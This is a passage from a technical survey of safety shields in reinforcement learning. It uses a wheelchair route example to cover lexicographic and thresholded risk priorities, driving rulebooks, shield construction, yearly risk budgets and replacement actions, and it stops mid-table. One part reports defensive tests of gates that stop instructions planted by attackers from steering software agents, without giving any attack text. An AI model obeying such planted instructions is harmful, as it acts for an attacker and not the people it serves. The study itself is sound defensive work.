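They prove that preferences satisfy these assumptions exactly when two numbers per outcome can represent them:

$$u(o)=\begin{cases}(0,\,u'(o)) & \text{if } o \text{ is safe},\\(-1,\,0) & \text{if } o \text{ is unsafe},\end{cases}$$

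where $u'$ is an ordinary utility function for safe outcomes. The expected value of the first number is the probability of safety minus 1. The agent therefore compares probabilities of safety first, and compares utilities only if those are equal, which is strict lexicographic priority. No single reward number can represent these preferences across all lotteries.

To extend the result to decisions over time, Shakerinava and colleagues add a memorylessness axiom, which requires that past events don't affect how the agent ranks possible futures. An event may also end the process, after which nothing that follows matters. For an event $e$ that doesn't end the process, followed by a sequence of events $\tau$, the utility is

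$$u(e\cdot\tau)=\big(u_1(\tau),\ (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is a sequence, not a tolerance. The first component sets present safety equal to future safety. The second includes the immediate reward $r(e)$ only if the sequence stays safe, and discounts later rewards by $\gamma(e)$.

The resulting model is a lexicographic Markov decision process. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, as in an ordinary Markov decision process, a single policy without randomness is optimal from every starting state, and that the agent can follow it by choosing the lexicographically best action in each state. Their proof requires a discount factor below 1 for every objective, but the Safety First model does not discount the probability of safety. The result still holds for that model if each trip has a maximum number of steps and the policy can depend on how many remain, because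 the agent can then find the best actions by working backwards from the last step.

Constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent maximises one expected quantity while keeping others within limits, lack this property. The best policy may depend on where the agent is likely to start, and it may have to be random. For example, if the designer limits only the wheelchair's average risk to 0.001, the chair does best by taking the short route on one trip in 16 and the middle route on the rest. The average risk is then 0.001, and the average utility rises from 7 to about 7.19. The user would occasionally face four times the permitted risk, because the middle route's lower risk keeps the average within the limit.

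A shield that checks the risk of each action prevents this, but a threshold still violates independence. If the short route is open only one day in ten, the plan "take the short route when it is open and the long route otherwise" has a risk of 0.0004, which is within the threshold. On a day when the short route is open, its risk is 0.004 and the shield blocks it. The shield's decision therefore depends on whether it assesses the plan in advance or the route on the day.

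By these axioms, strict priority is more coherent than thresholded priority, even though thresholded priority gives the more sensible route. But coherence doesn't settle whether avoiding a slightly higher chance of a collision should outweigh everything else, and it clearly shouldn't when the collision would only scrape a wheel. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that can't be traded off, and that such goals may be less common in practice.

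They also note that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For the three routes in the table, any penalty above 3,750 reproduces strict priority exactly. But if the building changes, someone has to set a new penalty.

### The cliff at the threshold

Thresholded priority avoids the extremes of strict priority, but it treats risks of 0.00099 and 0.00101 as different in kind. Two hypothetical routes show how poorly this can serve the user's interests.

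The first route has a risk of 0.001 and a utility of 4.1. The thresholded rule picks it over the long route, accepting the extra risk for a gain of 0.1 points, which makes sense only if the penalty for a collision is below 100 points. The second route has a risk of 0.0011 and a utility of 10. The rule rejects it in favour of the middle route, giving up 3 points to avoid an extra risk of 0.0003. That makes sense only if the penalty is above 10,000 points, so no single penalty is consistent with both decisions.

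A designer can fix the first problem by using a weighted sum below the threshold:

$$\arg\max_{a\,:\,\text{risk}(s,a)\le\delta}\big[u(s,a)-C\cdot\text{risk}(s,a)\big].$$

With $C=500$, the 4.1-point route scores 3.6 and loses to the long route, while the middle route still wins the original comparison with 6.6. Errors in the preference model can again lead to the choice of a riskier route, but never one with more risk than the threshold allows.

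The second problem remains, because any firm limit excludes something just beyond it. The case for a firm limit is that an assessor can check compliance without knowing anything about the user's scores. The exact number is always somewhat arbitrary, but a designer can give reasons for its rough size, as the next section explains.

### When safety rules conflict

Ranking safety above preference doesn't help when two safety rules conflict. If someone steps in front of the wheelchair, braking hard could tip the user out, while braking gently could hit the pedestrian. The mine pump had a similar problem when high water and methane occurred together.

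Censi and colleagues designed rulebooks for this situation at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. A rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. For a collision with a person, the measure might be the kinetic energy transferred to the body. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-priority rule.

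When all the rules are ranked in a single order, this is strict lexicographic priority. The order can also be partial. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 follow-up, explains that one rule can outrank another, be equal to it or be incomparable with it. Incomparable rules leave some choices to the manufacturer. Because violations are measured by degree, the car always has a least bad option, even if every available path breaks a rule.

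A rulebook can also express thresholded priority. If the wheelchair's top rule measures $\max(0,\ \text{risk}-0.001)$, the middle and long routes both score zero, so the chair chooses between them using the lower-ranked learned preference. If every route exceeded the threshold, the chair would take the least risky one.

Censi and colleagues show that adding a rule at the bottom of a rulebook never reverses a strict ranking already in place. A designer can therefore add a learned preference there without rechecking the rules above it.

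The order of the safety rules still matters. In one planning experiment, a car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when the researchers made its planner register two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path left more room to brake. When the rulebook put a higher priority on avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed but without being at fault.

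Censi and colleagues argue that priorities involving safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers. Their production system had about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses rulebooks to test vehicles. It formalises 19 driving objectives and reports that its rules and priorities align well with human judgments of driving. It also describes a score that adds $2^m$ penalty points for each broken rule, where $m$ is the number of lower-priority rules. If the rules are ranked in a single order, breaking one adds more points than breaking all the lower ones together, which adds only $2^m-1$. This weighted sum can reproduce strict priority because each rule counts only as broken or unbroken. If violations are graded and utilities are unbounded,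 no fixed set of weights can do this in every case.

Real-time controllers often only approximate a strict priority order. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) sorts driving rules into four tiers, from safety down to efficiency, and gives each tier a far larger penalty than the one below. Its controller solves all the tiers together, ten times a second, because solving them one after another would take several difficult optimisations per cycle.

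The researchers say this only biases the car towards safety, because a large enough lower-priority benefit can outweigh a safety violation. Their penalty also grows with the square of the violation, so it is close to zero for very small violations. The system enforces even collision avoidance through a penalty, and only the physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are absolute.

In 150 simulated traffic scenarios, average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was 0.04 percentage points lower than that of the recorded human drivers. But compliance dropped by 2 to 3 points on speed limits and on staying within the drivable area, mostly in the hardest scenarios.

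### Learning with safety first

The planners in these driving systems apply the priorities to options they can already evaluate, but a learning agent has to discover the consequences of its actions while respecting the same order. Skalse and colleagues developed two families of algorithms for this. The simpler one learns a separate value estimate for each objective, discards every action that isn't close enough to the best on safety, and then filters the remaining actions in the same way for the next objective.

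The method provably finds a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between any two action values. Designers usually can't know that difference beforehand. The method also doesn't guarantee safety during learning, so a wheelchair would still need a shield.

Skalse and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times in three simulated environments, with mixed results. In a large grid with unsafe squares, one lexicographic algorithm was the safest method but never earned any reward. Two others earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the competing methods.

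At a busy road intersection, every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, yet still learned to collect more reward. The researchers call this failing gracefully. For a safety application, it is a warning that an agent that can't find a safer policy will still pursue the user's preference.

In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) examined further weaknesses in this kind of learning, including agents that never reach their goal. They proposed an algorithm that improves the most important unmet objective while trying to preserve those ranked above it.

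Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, avoid dangerous experiments by learning only from recorded data. Their basic algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It learns to predict the future reward and the future safety cost of each recorded action.
2. It trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a low predicted cost.
3. It adjusts the same policy towards actions with a high predicted reward, minus a penalty for cost. The penalty rises when the average cost exceeds a limit $\kappa$ and falls when the cost is below it.

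LexiSafe uses thresholded priority, despite its name, because its third step accepts any policy with an expected cost of at most $\kappa$. In the code, the penalty works much like $C$ in a weighted sum, except that the software keeps adjusting the penalty.

Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the expected cost of the policy after safety training. Leaving out the terms for network size and confidence, it has the form

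$$\text{expected cost}\ \le\ \kappa+O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{B}}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded steps. $B$ limits how much more often the learned policy can visit a situation than the recorded data do. Halving the possible excess takes four times as much data. Doubling the effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, takes 16 times as much.

A second theorem bounds how much reward the final policy loses, but neither theorem bounds that policy's safety cost. Yang and colleagues expect the reward stage to preserve safety and rely on experiments to support this. They also concede that data coverage is hard to verify. If the data included no trips on the blocked short route, the guarantee would not cover that route, the only one in dispute.

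The experiments covered 12 simulated tasks, with 250 test runs for each. The table compares LexiSafe with the two other methods that stayed within the cost limit on every task. Higher rewards are better, and a cost below 1 is within the limit.

| Method | Reward, Safety Gym (5 tasks) | Cost | Reward, Bullet Safety Gym (7 tasks) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
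| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The three remaining methods exceeded the limit on three, five and eight tasks. LexiSafe earned slightly more reward than LSPC-O, but its average cost was more than four times as high in the first group and about twice as high in the second. Yang and colleagues count any cost below 1 as safe, whatever the exact figure. Under a thresholded rule like this, the agent has no reason to reduce its cost further once it is below the limit. The costs are averages, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

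A second version of LexiSafe handles several safety goals in order of priority. In a driving simulator, Yang and colleagues trained it first to reduce crashes, then to reduce speeding, and then to increase reward. It met each safety limit in turn and stayed within the earlier limits while pursuing the later goals. It also followed the order when they made reducing speeding the first priority.

They compared it with a standard learner that used a weighted sum, with the weight on speeding fixed at 1 and the weight on crashes set to 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000. None of these weights produced a satisfactory policy. The comparison used one driving environment and one underlying learning algorithm, so a better-tuned weighted sum might still have worked. But a wheelchair designer would also have to search for a good weight, and repeat the search whenever the user's scores changed.

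## Setting how much risk the shield permits

Thresholded priority lets the user's preference decide among all the actions that are safe enough, so someone has to choose the threshold. The wheelchair's figure of 0.001 is incomplete because a shield can apply it to each action separately or to the whole trip, and the resulting guarantees differ. Even with a limit per trip, someone still has to calculate the total risk over a year of trips.

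### What minimal interference requires

Heck and colleagues define minimal interference for whole policies. They treat a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's proposed choice, and returns the choice to execute. The shield allows a policy if it returns every choice of that policy unchanged. A policy is safe if its probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, measured from the start, is at most $\delta$. A shield then has to meet two requirements:

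- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the agent and shield together behave like a safe policy.
- **Minimal interference:** the shield allows every safe policy.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, discusses correctness and interference in a framework broad enough to cover games, Markov decision processes and classifiers.

Minimal interference protects an agent from being overridden only if the agent is already safe. If the user's favourite policy slightly exceeds the risk threshold, a minimally interfering shield may replace it with one the user hates. To limit that loss, a designer has to assign a penalty to each intervention. Cano Córdoba does this for shields that enforce fairness between groups, keeping the fairness constraint strict and minimising the total penalty.

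With a threshold of zero, the classical shield from the first section meets both requirements. Any policy that takes an action the shield blocks has some probability of harm, so the shield never corrects a safe policy. The shield can check one action at a time because the total probability of harm is zero only if every action the policy takes adds no risk.

This shield is also unique, except in what it substitutes for a blocked choice. Any shield that meets both requirements allows every safe policy, and it can't allow an unsafe one, because an allowed policy runs unchanged. All such shields therefore allow exactly the same policies.

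A shield can meet both requirements and still block nearly every action. Heck and colleagues tested the classical shield in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. It allowed 2% of the actions chosen by an agent trained purely for reward. This met both requirements because almost all of those actions carried some risk.

### Why no shield can do both once some risk is allowed

Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where no shield meets both requirements. Their example uses a threshold of 0.5 and has only five states. The agent goes left or right at random, with equal probability. On each side it can take a careful action, which is harmless, or a risky one, which always ends in the unsafe state.

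An agent that takes the risky action on only one side, left or right, comes to harm with probability 0.5, so its policy is safe. An agent that takes it on both sides is certain to come to harm.

Suppose a shield meets both requirements, we pair it with the agent that takes the risk on both sides, and chance sends that agent left.

- If the shield blocks the risky action, it also blocks it for the agent that takes risks only on the left. The two agents have behaved identically so far, and the shield's input contains nothing else. But the second agent is safe, so the shield has broken the minimal interference requirement.
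- If the shield permits the risky action on the left, it has to block it on the right to keep the total at 0.5. It then also blocks the agent that takes risks only on the right, which is safe too.

The shield fails in either case. For other thresholds, Heck and colleagues add a random step before the fork. They choose this step so that the total risk stays within the threshold if and only if the risk at the fork is at most one half.

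A limit on total risk depends on all the paths the agent might have taken, but a shield observes only one. Heck and colleagues show that a shield that allows two policies must also allow any mixture of them. A mixture is a policy whose every possible history could have come from one of the two. For example, "risky on both sides" is a mixture of "risky on the left" and "risky on the right". It follows from their results that a shield with both properties exists exactly when mixing safe policies always yields a safe policy. This is true when the threshold is zero or so high that every policy is safe. For thresholds in between, it depends on the environment.

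### Limiting each action separately

The probabilistic shield in the first section permits an action if $\text{risk}(s,a)\le\delta$. This limits the risk of each action but not the total risk. The formula assumes the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step onwards, but the shield permits another risk of up to $\delta$ at that step.

A three-step example from Heck and colleagues shows how the excess builds up. The last step carries a 10% chance of harm whatever the agent does. At each of the first two steps, the agent can take a dangerous action that adds a 10% chance of harm or a safe one that adds none. The first dangerous action has a risk of $0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19$, and so does the second, so a shield that checks them separately against a threshold of 0.2 permits both. An agent that takes both comes to harm with probability $1-0.9^3=0.271$.

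*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* accepts this weakness openly. One of its examples limits the probability of harm to 0.1 over four steps, which any policy meets if it takes a certain risky action at most once. The article considers three possible shields:

1. A shield that permits the action whenever careful behaviour afterwards would still meet the limit. The agent can then take the risk at every step and break the limit.
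2. A shield that permits the action only if the agent hasn't taken it before. Such shields are hard to compute, and they hold past risks against the agent even when nothing went wrong.
3. A shield that never permits the action. In other environments this approach can leave no permitted actions at all, even though safe policies exist.

The article adopts option 1, and Pranger and Könighofer's software uses the same rule. This is reasonable for the wheelchair as long as the route is a single decision. If the chair makes many risky decisions per trip, the total risk for the trip can exceed 0.001 even when each decision stays within that threshold.

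### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep a running account of the whole episode. Their optimistic shield adds up how much riskier the agent has been than the safest possible policy. It permits the next action as long as the sum stays within the budget:

$$\sum_{k}\Pr(h_k)\,\big[\text{risk}(s_k,a_k)-v(s_k)\big]\ \le\ \delta-v(s_0).$$

Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of getting that far, and $v(s)$ is the minimum risk from state $s$, as in the first section. (For an agent that randomises, the risk is the average over its possible actions.)

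In the three-step chain, the budget is $0.2-0.1=0.1$. The first dangerous action uses $0.19-0.1=0.09$. The second would add $0.9\times0.09=0.081$, exceeding the budget, so the shield blocks it and the total stays within the threshold.

The same calculation fails at the fork. The budget is 0.5, and the risky action on the left uses $0.5\times(1-0)=0.5$, so the shield permits it. When chance sends the agent right, none of the budget has been used, so the shield permits the risky action there as well. The formula counts no risk from the side the agent didn't visit, as if the agent would always act safely there. An agent that always takes the risk therefore comes to harm every time.

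The pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption about the paths not taken. Let $w(s)$ be the highest probability of harm that any policy could cause from $s$, and $w(s,a)$ the same figure once the agent has taken action $a$. The shield permits a risky action only after the agent has been careful enough:

$$\sum_{k}\Pr(h_k)\,\big[w(s_k)-w(s_k,a_k)\big]\ \ge\ w(s_0)-\delta.$$

At the fork the agent needs $1-0.5=0.5$ to pass. A risky action contributes nothing, so the shield blocks it on both sides.

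The optimistic shield allows every safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices made so far could belong to some safe policy. The pessimistic shield guarantees the threshold, but it blocks some actions needlessly. In the experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as the classical shield, while the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous ones. Neither works well for a designer who wants both a firm limit and some freedom for the user.

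### Building a shield from logged choices

At the fork, a shield could safely permit the risky action on one side, but the pessimistic shield doesn't. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. They prove that at least one saturated shield exists whenever some policy meets the threshold, but for environments with loops the proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding such a shield.

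There are usually many saturated shields. At the fork, one permits the risky action only on the left and another permits it only on the right. Others split the allowance, letting the agent take the risk with probability up to $p$ on the left and up to $1-p$ on the right, for any $p$ between 0 and 1. The worst total is always $0.5p+0.5(1-p)=0.5$. None of these shields allows everything another allows, so none is the most permissive.

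In practice, Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield step by step, using a log of the choices an agent has proposed:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take the next logged choice and add it to what the shield permits, together with the earlier choices that lead to it.
3. Compute the highest probability of harm that any agent could now cause.
4. Keep the addition if that probability is at most $\delta$, and discard it otherwise. Return to step 2.

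If the fork's log lists the risky action on the left first, allowing that action raises the worst case from 0 to 0.5, and the shield keeps it. Also allowing the risky action on the right would raise the worst case to 1, so the shield discards that one. If the log lists the two actions in the reverse order, the shield keeps the action on the right and discards the one on the left. Every intermediate shield is safe, so the designer can stop at any point.

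An online version gathers the log while the agent runs and updates the shield after each episode. It blocks each new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, and may permit that choice from the next episode on.

The table shows three of the benchmarks, all with an agent trained for reward alone. Each cell gives the probability of harm, followed by the share of actions the shield allowed. The fixed-increment shield, a version of an older design, blocks any action that raises the minimum risk by more than a set amount.

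| Benchmark and threshold | Risk without a shield | Classical | Fixed-increment | Built from a log | Built online | Built from a log, ignoring history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% | 0; 2% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% | 0.047; 84% | 0.044; 84% |
| Drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% | 0.160; 54% | 0.054; 24% |

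The fixed-increment shield either behaved like the classical one or had no effect, and in the last two rows it exceeded the threshold. The shields built from a log used almost exactly the permitted risk and allowed many more actions than the classical shield, except in power management, where the classical shield was already fairly permissive.

A shield that ignores history is more compact, and it can learn from fewer examples because it applies each decision to every visit to the same state. Ignoring history did no harm in power management but removed the shield's whole benefit in the corridor, presumably because whether a step was acceptable there depended on the risks the agent had already taken.

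These shields interfere with agents that are already safe, as the theorem leads one to expect. A cautious drone agent had an unshielded risk of 0.014, well below a threshold of 0.05, yet the shield built from a log still blocked about 14% of its actions. The theorem doesn't explain this case, since some safe shield would have allowed everything that one agent did. The more likely reason is that the log didn't cover enough of the situations the agent met.

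The main drawback is the amount of data the method needs. In most of the benchmarks, the share of allowed actions levelled off after about 40,000 construction steps. A wheelchair would take a long time to log that many choices, but the method needs a model of the environment anyway, so a designer could generate much of the log in simulation. Computing time was not an obstacle, since even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries a second.

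### Why the shield shouldn't loosen during a trip

Blocking a choice that the next update will permit seems wasteful, so the shield could admit a new choice as soon as it passes the safety check.

If the shield at the fork starts by permitting neither risky action and updates after every step, it can become unsafe. Whether chance sends the agent left or right, when the agent proposes the risky action there, the check finds a worst-case risk of 0.5 and the shield permits it. Each check is correct, but an agent that always proposes the risky action is certain to come to harm, because the shield permits that action on whichever side the agent reaches. To keep the total risk at 0.5, the shield has to choose one side on which to permit the risky action before chance sends the agent left or right. Heck and colleagues prove that updating at every step can let unsafe policies through and that updating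 between episodes prevents this.

If the software or a carer changes the wheelchair's shield to permit more risk, the change should wait until the current trip ends. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests relaxing the threshold as an agent becomes more proficient. This is compatible with a limit on each trip if the new threshold applies from the start of the next trip.

### Letting preferences choose between safe shields

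Several saturated shields meet the same threshold, and the order in which choices are admitted determines which one the construction approaches. The designer can therefore order the choices by the user's preferences, so that the shield admits those the user cares about most before others use up the risk budget. This doesn't weaken the bound, because the check in step 3 doesn't depend on why a choice came first. Heck and colleagues don't discuss user preferences, so this use of ordering is an inference from their results, but they do point out that admitting less useful choices early can keep out more useful ones later.

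Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lift works on half of all mornings. When it works, the wheelchair goes through the lobby, and otherwise it goes through the yard. Each route has a shortcut with a collision probability of 0.002 and a slow path with no collision risk. The threshold for the morning trip, averaged over both routes, is 0.001, so the shield can permit one shortcut but not both. The user's learned utility is higher for the shortcut than for the slow path, by 3 points in the lobby and 1 point in the yard.

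| Admitted first | Total collision risk per trip | Average gain in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby shortcut | 0.001 | 1.5 |
| Yard shortcut | 0.001 | 0.5 |

If the program has learned the preference wrongly and admits the yard shortcut first, the user loses a point of utility on average but faces no extra risk. Thresholded priority offers the same protection, but for a single choice rather than for the construction of the shield.

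Sorting by utility alone can waste the risk budget. A choice that gains 3 points and uses all of the remaining risk would keep out two choices that each gain 2 points and use half of it. Sorting by average gain per unit of risk would do better in this case, though it doesn't always find the best combination. The log also has to contain the choices the user wants, but an agent behind a pre-shield never proposes a blocked action, so the designer would have to add the blocked ones from the learned preference.

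A more serious reservation is that the limit of 0.001 is an average over mornings with and without a working lift. On a morning when the lift works, the chair enters the lobby shortcut with a collision probability of 0.002, twice the limit. A limit of 0.001 on each action would block both shortcuts. A designer who thinks no single morning should carry that much risk can apply the per-action limit first, then use preferences to rank the remaining actions.

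### How the number changes behaviour

In the drone demonstration from the first section, a lower threshold meant fewer crashes during training. The drone earned the most reward with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, so reward didn't follow the same order as crashes.

Raising the permitted risk from 0 to 0.03 opened the route between the buildings, but a further increase to 0.05 opened no new route. The effect was similarly uneven in the drone benchmark of Heck and colleagues. With the shield built from a log, the reward-seeking agent could take 22% of its actions at a threshold of 0.01, 26% at 0.05 and 66% at 0.2. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent beside a lava field, on tiles where it had a 10% chance of slipping. Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both kept it back from the edge and let it earn a high reward early in training. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept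 falling into the lava throughout training.

The exact threshold often matters less than which options lie on either side of it. For the wheelchair, every threshold from 0.0008 up to just below 0.004 permits the middle and long routes and blocks the short one. Within that range, the designer can choose a threshold according to which estimate is more likely to be wrong. A threshold too close to 0.0008 will block the middle route if its estimated risk rises slightly, and one too close to 0.004 will permit the short route if its estimated risk falls slightly. The second mistake is more dangerous, which is a reason to stay near the lower end. A threshold of 0.001 leaves the middle route a margin of 25%.

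The designer has to set the range without using the list of routes. If the designer looks at the routes first and then picks a threshold that admits the user's favourite, the threshold reflects a preference rather than a safety limit. The designer would do better to start with how many collisions are acceptable over the time the user will spend in the chair.

### From one trip to a year

If each trip has a collision probability of $p$ and the trips are independent, the probability of at least one collision in $n$ trips is

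$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For the middle route, with $p=0.0008$, this comes to about 7.7% over 100 trips.

| Period | Trips | Middle route ($p=0.0008$) | At the threshold ($p=0.001$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trip | 1 | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| 25 days at four trips a day | 100 | 7.7% | 9.5% |
| One year at four trips a day | 1,460 | 69% | 77% |

If the trips aren't independent, the probability of at least one collision is still at most $np$, which is 8% for 100 trips on the middle route.

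A threshold that seems strict for one trip can still leave a collision likely over a year of trips. Whether that is tolerable depends on what counts as a collision. Brushing a door frame once a year may be fine, but a fall is not. It makes sense to set separate thresholds for contact and injury, each defined over its own time period.

The calculation also works backwards. To keep the yearly probability at $\Delta$, the limit for each trip has to be

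$$\delta=1-(1-\Delta)^{1/n}\approx\frac{\Delta}{n},$$

where the approximation is good for small $\Delta$. A yearly limit of 10% over 1,460 trips gives about 0.00007 per trip, or one collision in 14,000 trips. That would rule out the middle route, leaving only the long one. The user's conflict with the shield would become worse without any change in the building, the chair or the preference, because the designer had specified the same kind of limit over a longer period.

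A limit on the yearly total can also allow more variety than a fixed limit on each trip. Suppose the risks of 100 trips may add up to 0.1. Taking the middle route every time uses 0.08, which leaves enough to take the short route instead on six trips. The user could save these for days when time matters. Each of those six trips would carry a risk of 0.004, so a yearly limit is better suited to minor harms, such as a scraped wheel, than to serious injuries.

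To enforce a yearly risk budget, the shield has to count every risky trip against it, including trips that ended safely. After a month without a collision, the user may feel that the chair should start again with a full budget, but resetting the budget every month would allow up to twelve times as much risk over the year.

### When the shield relies on a classifier

The calculations above assume that the shield has correct information about its surroundings. Many shields depend on a classifier that can be wrong, such as one that uses camera images to estimate whether someone is about to step out of a doorway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person steps out on 1% of trips, that the classifier misses 5% of them, and that each miss ends in a collision. This adds $0.01\times0.05=0.0005$ to the risk of every trip. If the middle route's 0.0008 leaves out such errors, the total is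 about 0.0013 and the route no longer meets the threshold. To meet it, the classifier can miss at most 2% of the people who step out.

A designer can make the classifier more cautious so that it misses fewer people, but it will then block the route more often when no one is there. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyzes this tradeoff for software agents that send emails and transfer money. A gate, a form of shield, inspects each action before it takes effect. The gate can check some rules exactly, such as a daily cap on payments to one recipient. For others, such as a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, it relies on a classifier's score.

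Ray's analysis uses the probability $\beta$ that the gate permits a violating action (a miss) and the probability that it blocks a compliant one (a false block). For a fixed set of circumstances, there is a lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate:

$$B^{*}(\beta)=\min\{\text{false-block rate of any rule with miss rate at most }\beta\}.$$

The best rule compares how likely the observed evidence is under a violation with how likely it is under a compliant action, and blocks the action when the ratio is high enough. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The curve $B^{*}$ falls as $\beta$ rises, and no rule that uses the same information can get below it. Once the gate is on the curve, combining the same scores differently won't help, but a second camera might because it supplies new information.

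Misses accumulate like collisions. If each of $H$ actions is a violation with probability $q$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one miss is

$$1-(1-q\beta)^H.$$

If each of 20 independent actions has probability $q=0.05$ of being unsafe and the shield misses 10% of unsafe actions, the chance that at least one unsafe action gets through is about 9.5%. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a miss rate of about 1%, and the shield's tradeoff curve between misses and false blocks determines how often it would then block safe actions.

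A designer rarely knows the curve, but can set the gate's cut-off using examples of known violations. Ray applies conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses the scores of these examples to pick a cut-off that limits the average miss rate, without assuming any particular distribution. If the miss rate for each action is at most $\delta/H$, the probability of an unsafe episode is at most $\delta$. The guarantee holds only if the examples are representative of the violations that occur in use. It does not limit false blocks, so a gate that blocks everything also satisfies it.

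Ray observed that outcome when testing 23 classifiers on 132 short instructions, 35 of them violations. With a target miss rate of 5%, the method made every classifier block every instruction. With a target of 10%, the classifier Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of the compliant instructions.

The small sample was probably part of the problem. Standard conformal calibration needs at least 19 examples of violations to certify a miss rate of 5%. Splitting 35 in half leaves only 17 or 18, so even a perfect classifier would have had to block everything. Certifying a miss rate of 0.1% takes at least 999 examples.

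Ray also ran an agent through 949 episodes with no gate and with each of two gates, and counted how often an instruction planted by an attacker succeeded.

| Gate | Share of calls stopped | Planted instructions that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lighter | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Stricter | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The lighter gate's effect on planted instructions could have been due to chance. The stricter gate clearly worked, but it stopped most of what the agent tried to do.

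These effects are hard to predict from logs recorded without a gate, because blocking an action changes what comes next. Ray gives the example of two systems that behave identically until the first block, after which one stops safely and the other tries a new violation. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, the lighter gate prevented 29 successful attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was in place. A designer therefore has to measure a threshold's effects with the shield running. For a wheelchair, those effects include the user's reactions, since people may switch off a shield they find too strict.

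## Choosing the action that replaces a blocked one

When a shield blocks an action, the system has to do something else, even if it only stops. With the wheelchair's short route blocked, the middle and long routes are both safe enough, so the choice between them affects only how much the user loses. A pre-shield leaves this choice to the agent, while a post-shield needs a rule for making it.

### Rules for choosing a replacement

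*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes two common replacement rules that ignore the agent's original choice. The shield can pick at random from the actions it has verified as safe, or it can hand control to a failsafe controller, such as one that brakes. In a fast-moving scene, the system may not have time to compute the whole set of safe actions, leaving the failsafe controller as the only feasible choice.

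Projection keeps as close as possible to the blocked action $a$:

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a\in\text{Permitted}(s)}\text{dist}(a,\hat a).$$

Replacing a blocked action with the nearest safe one works for steering angles and motor speeds, which have natural distances. Discrete actions, such as choosing a route, may have no natural distance, so a designer has to define one.

The basic shield of Alshiekh and colleagues replaces a blocked action with an arbitrary safe one that the designer fixed in advance. A shield can instead choose the agent's highest-ranked safe action. For agents that choose at random according to learned probabilities, *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) similarly sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and rescales the rest. If an agent would take the short route 80% of the time, the middle route 15% and the long route 5%, blocking the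 short route raises the other two to 75% and 25%.

The agent's ranking matches the user's only if the agent trained on the user's preferences. An agent that trained to save battery power may rank the long route second because that route has no ramps. If the system has a separate learned utility $u(s,a)$, the shield can instead execute the permitted action with the highest value.

| Replacement rule | Wheelchair's route | Utility lost |
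|---|---|---|
| Random safe action | Middle or long, equally often | 4.5 on average |
| Least risky action | Long | 6 |
| Nearest safe action | Undefined without a distance between routes | Unknown |
| Agent's next-ranked action | Depends on what the agent trained on | 3 or 6 |
| Highest learned preference | Middle | 3 |

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking (their term for pre-shielding) on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. All three methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. But these tasks had no user, so the result gives little guidance about which replacement action a person would want.

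### When the nearest safe action is the wrong one

Suppose the wheelchair is heading straight down a corridor and a trolley is in the way. The shield permits any turn of at least 4 degrees to the left or 12 degrees to the right (both numbers are invented). Turning left takes the chair over a raised metal strip, which jolts the user's sore back. The floor on the right is smooth.

| Heading | Change in steering | Learned utility | Permitted? |
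|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0° | 10 | No |
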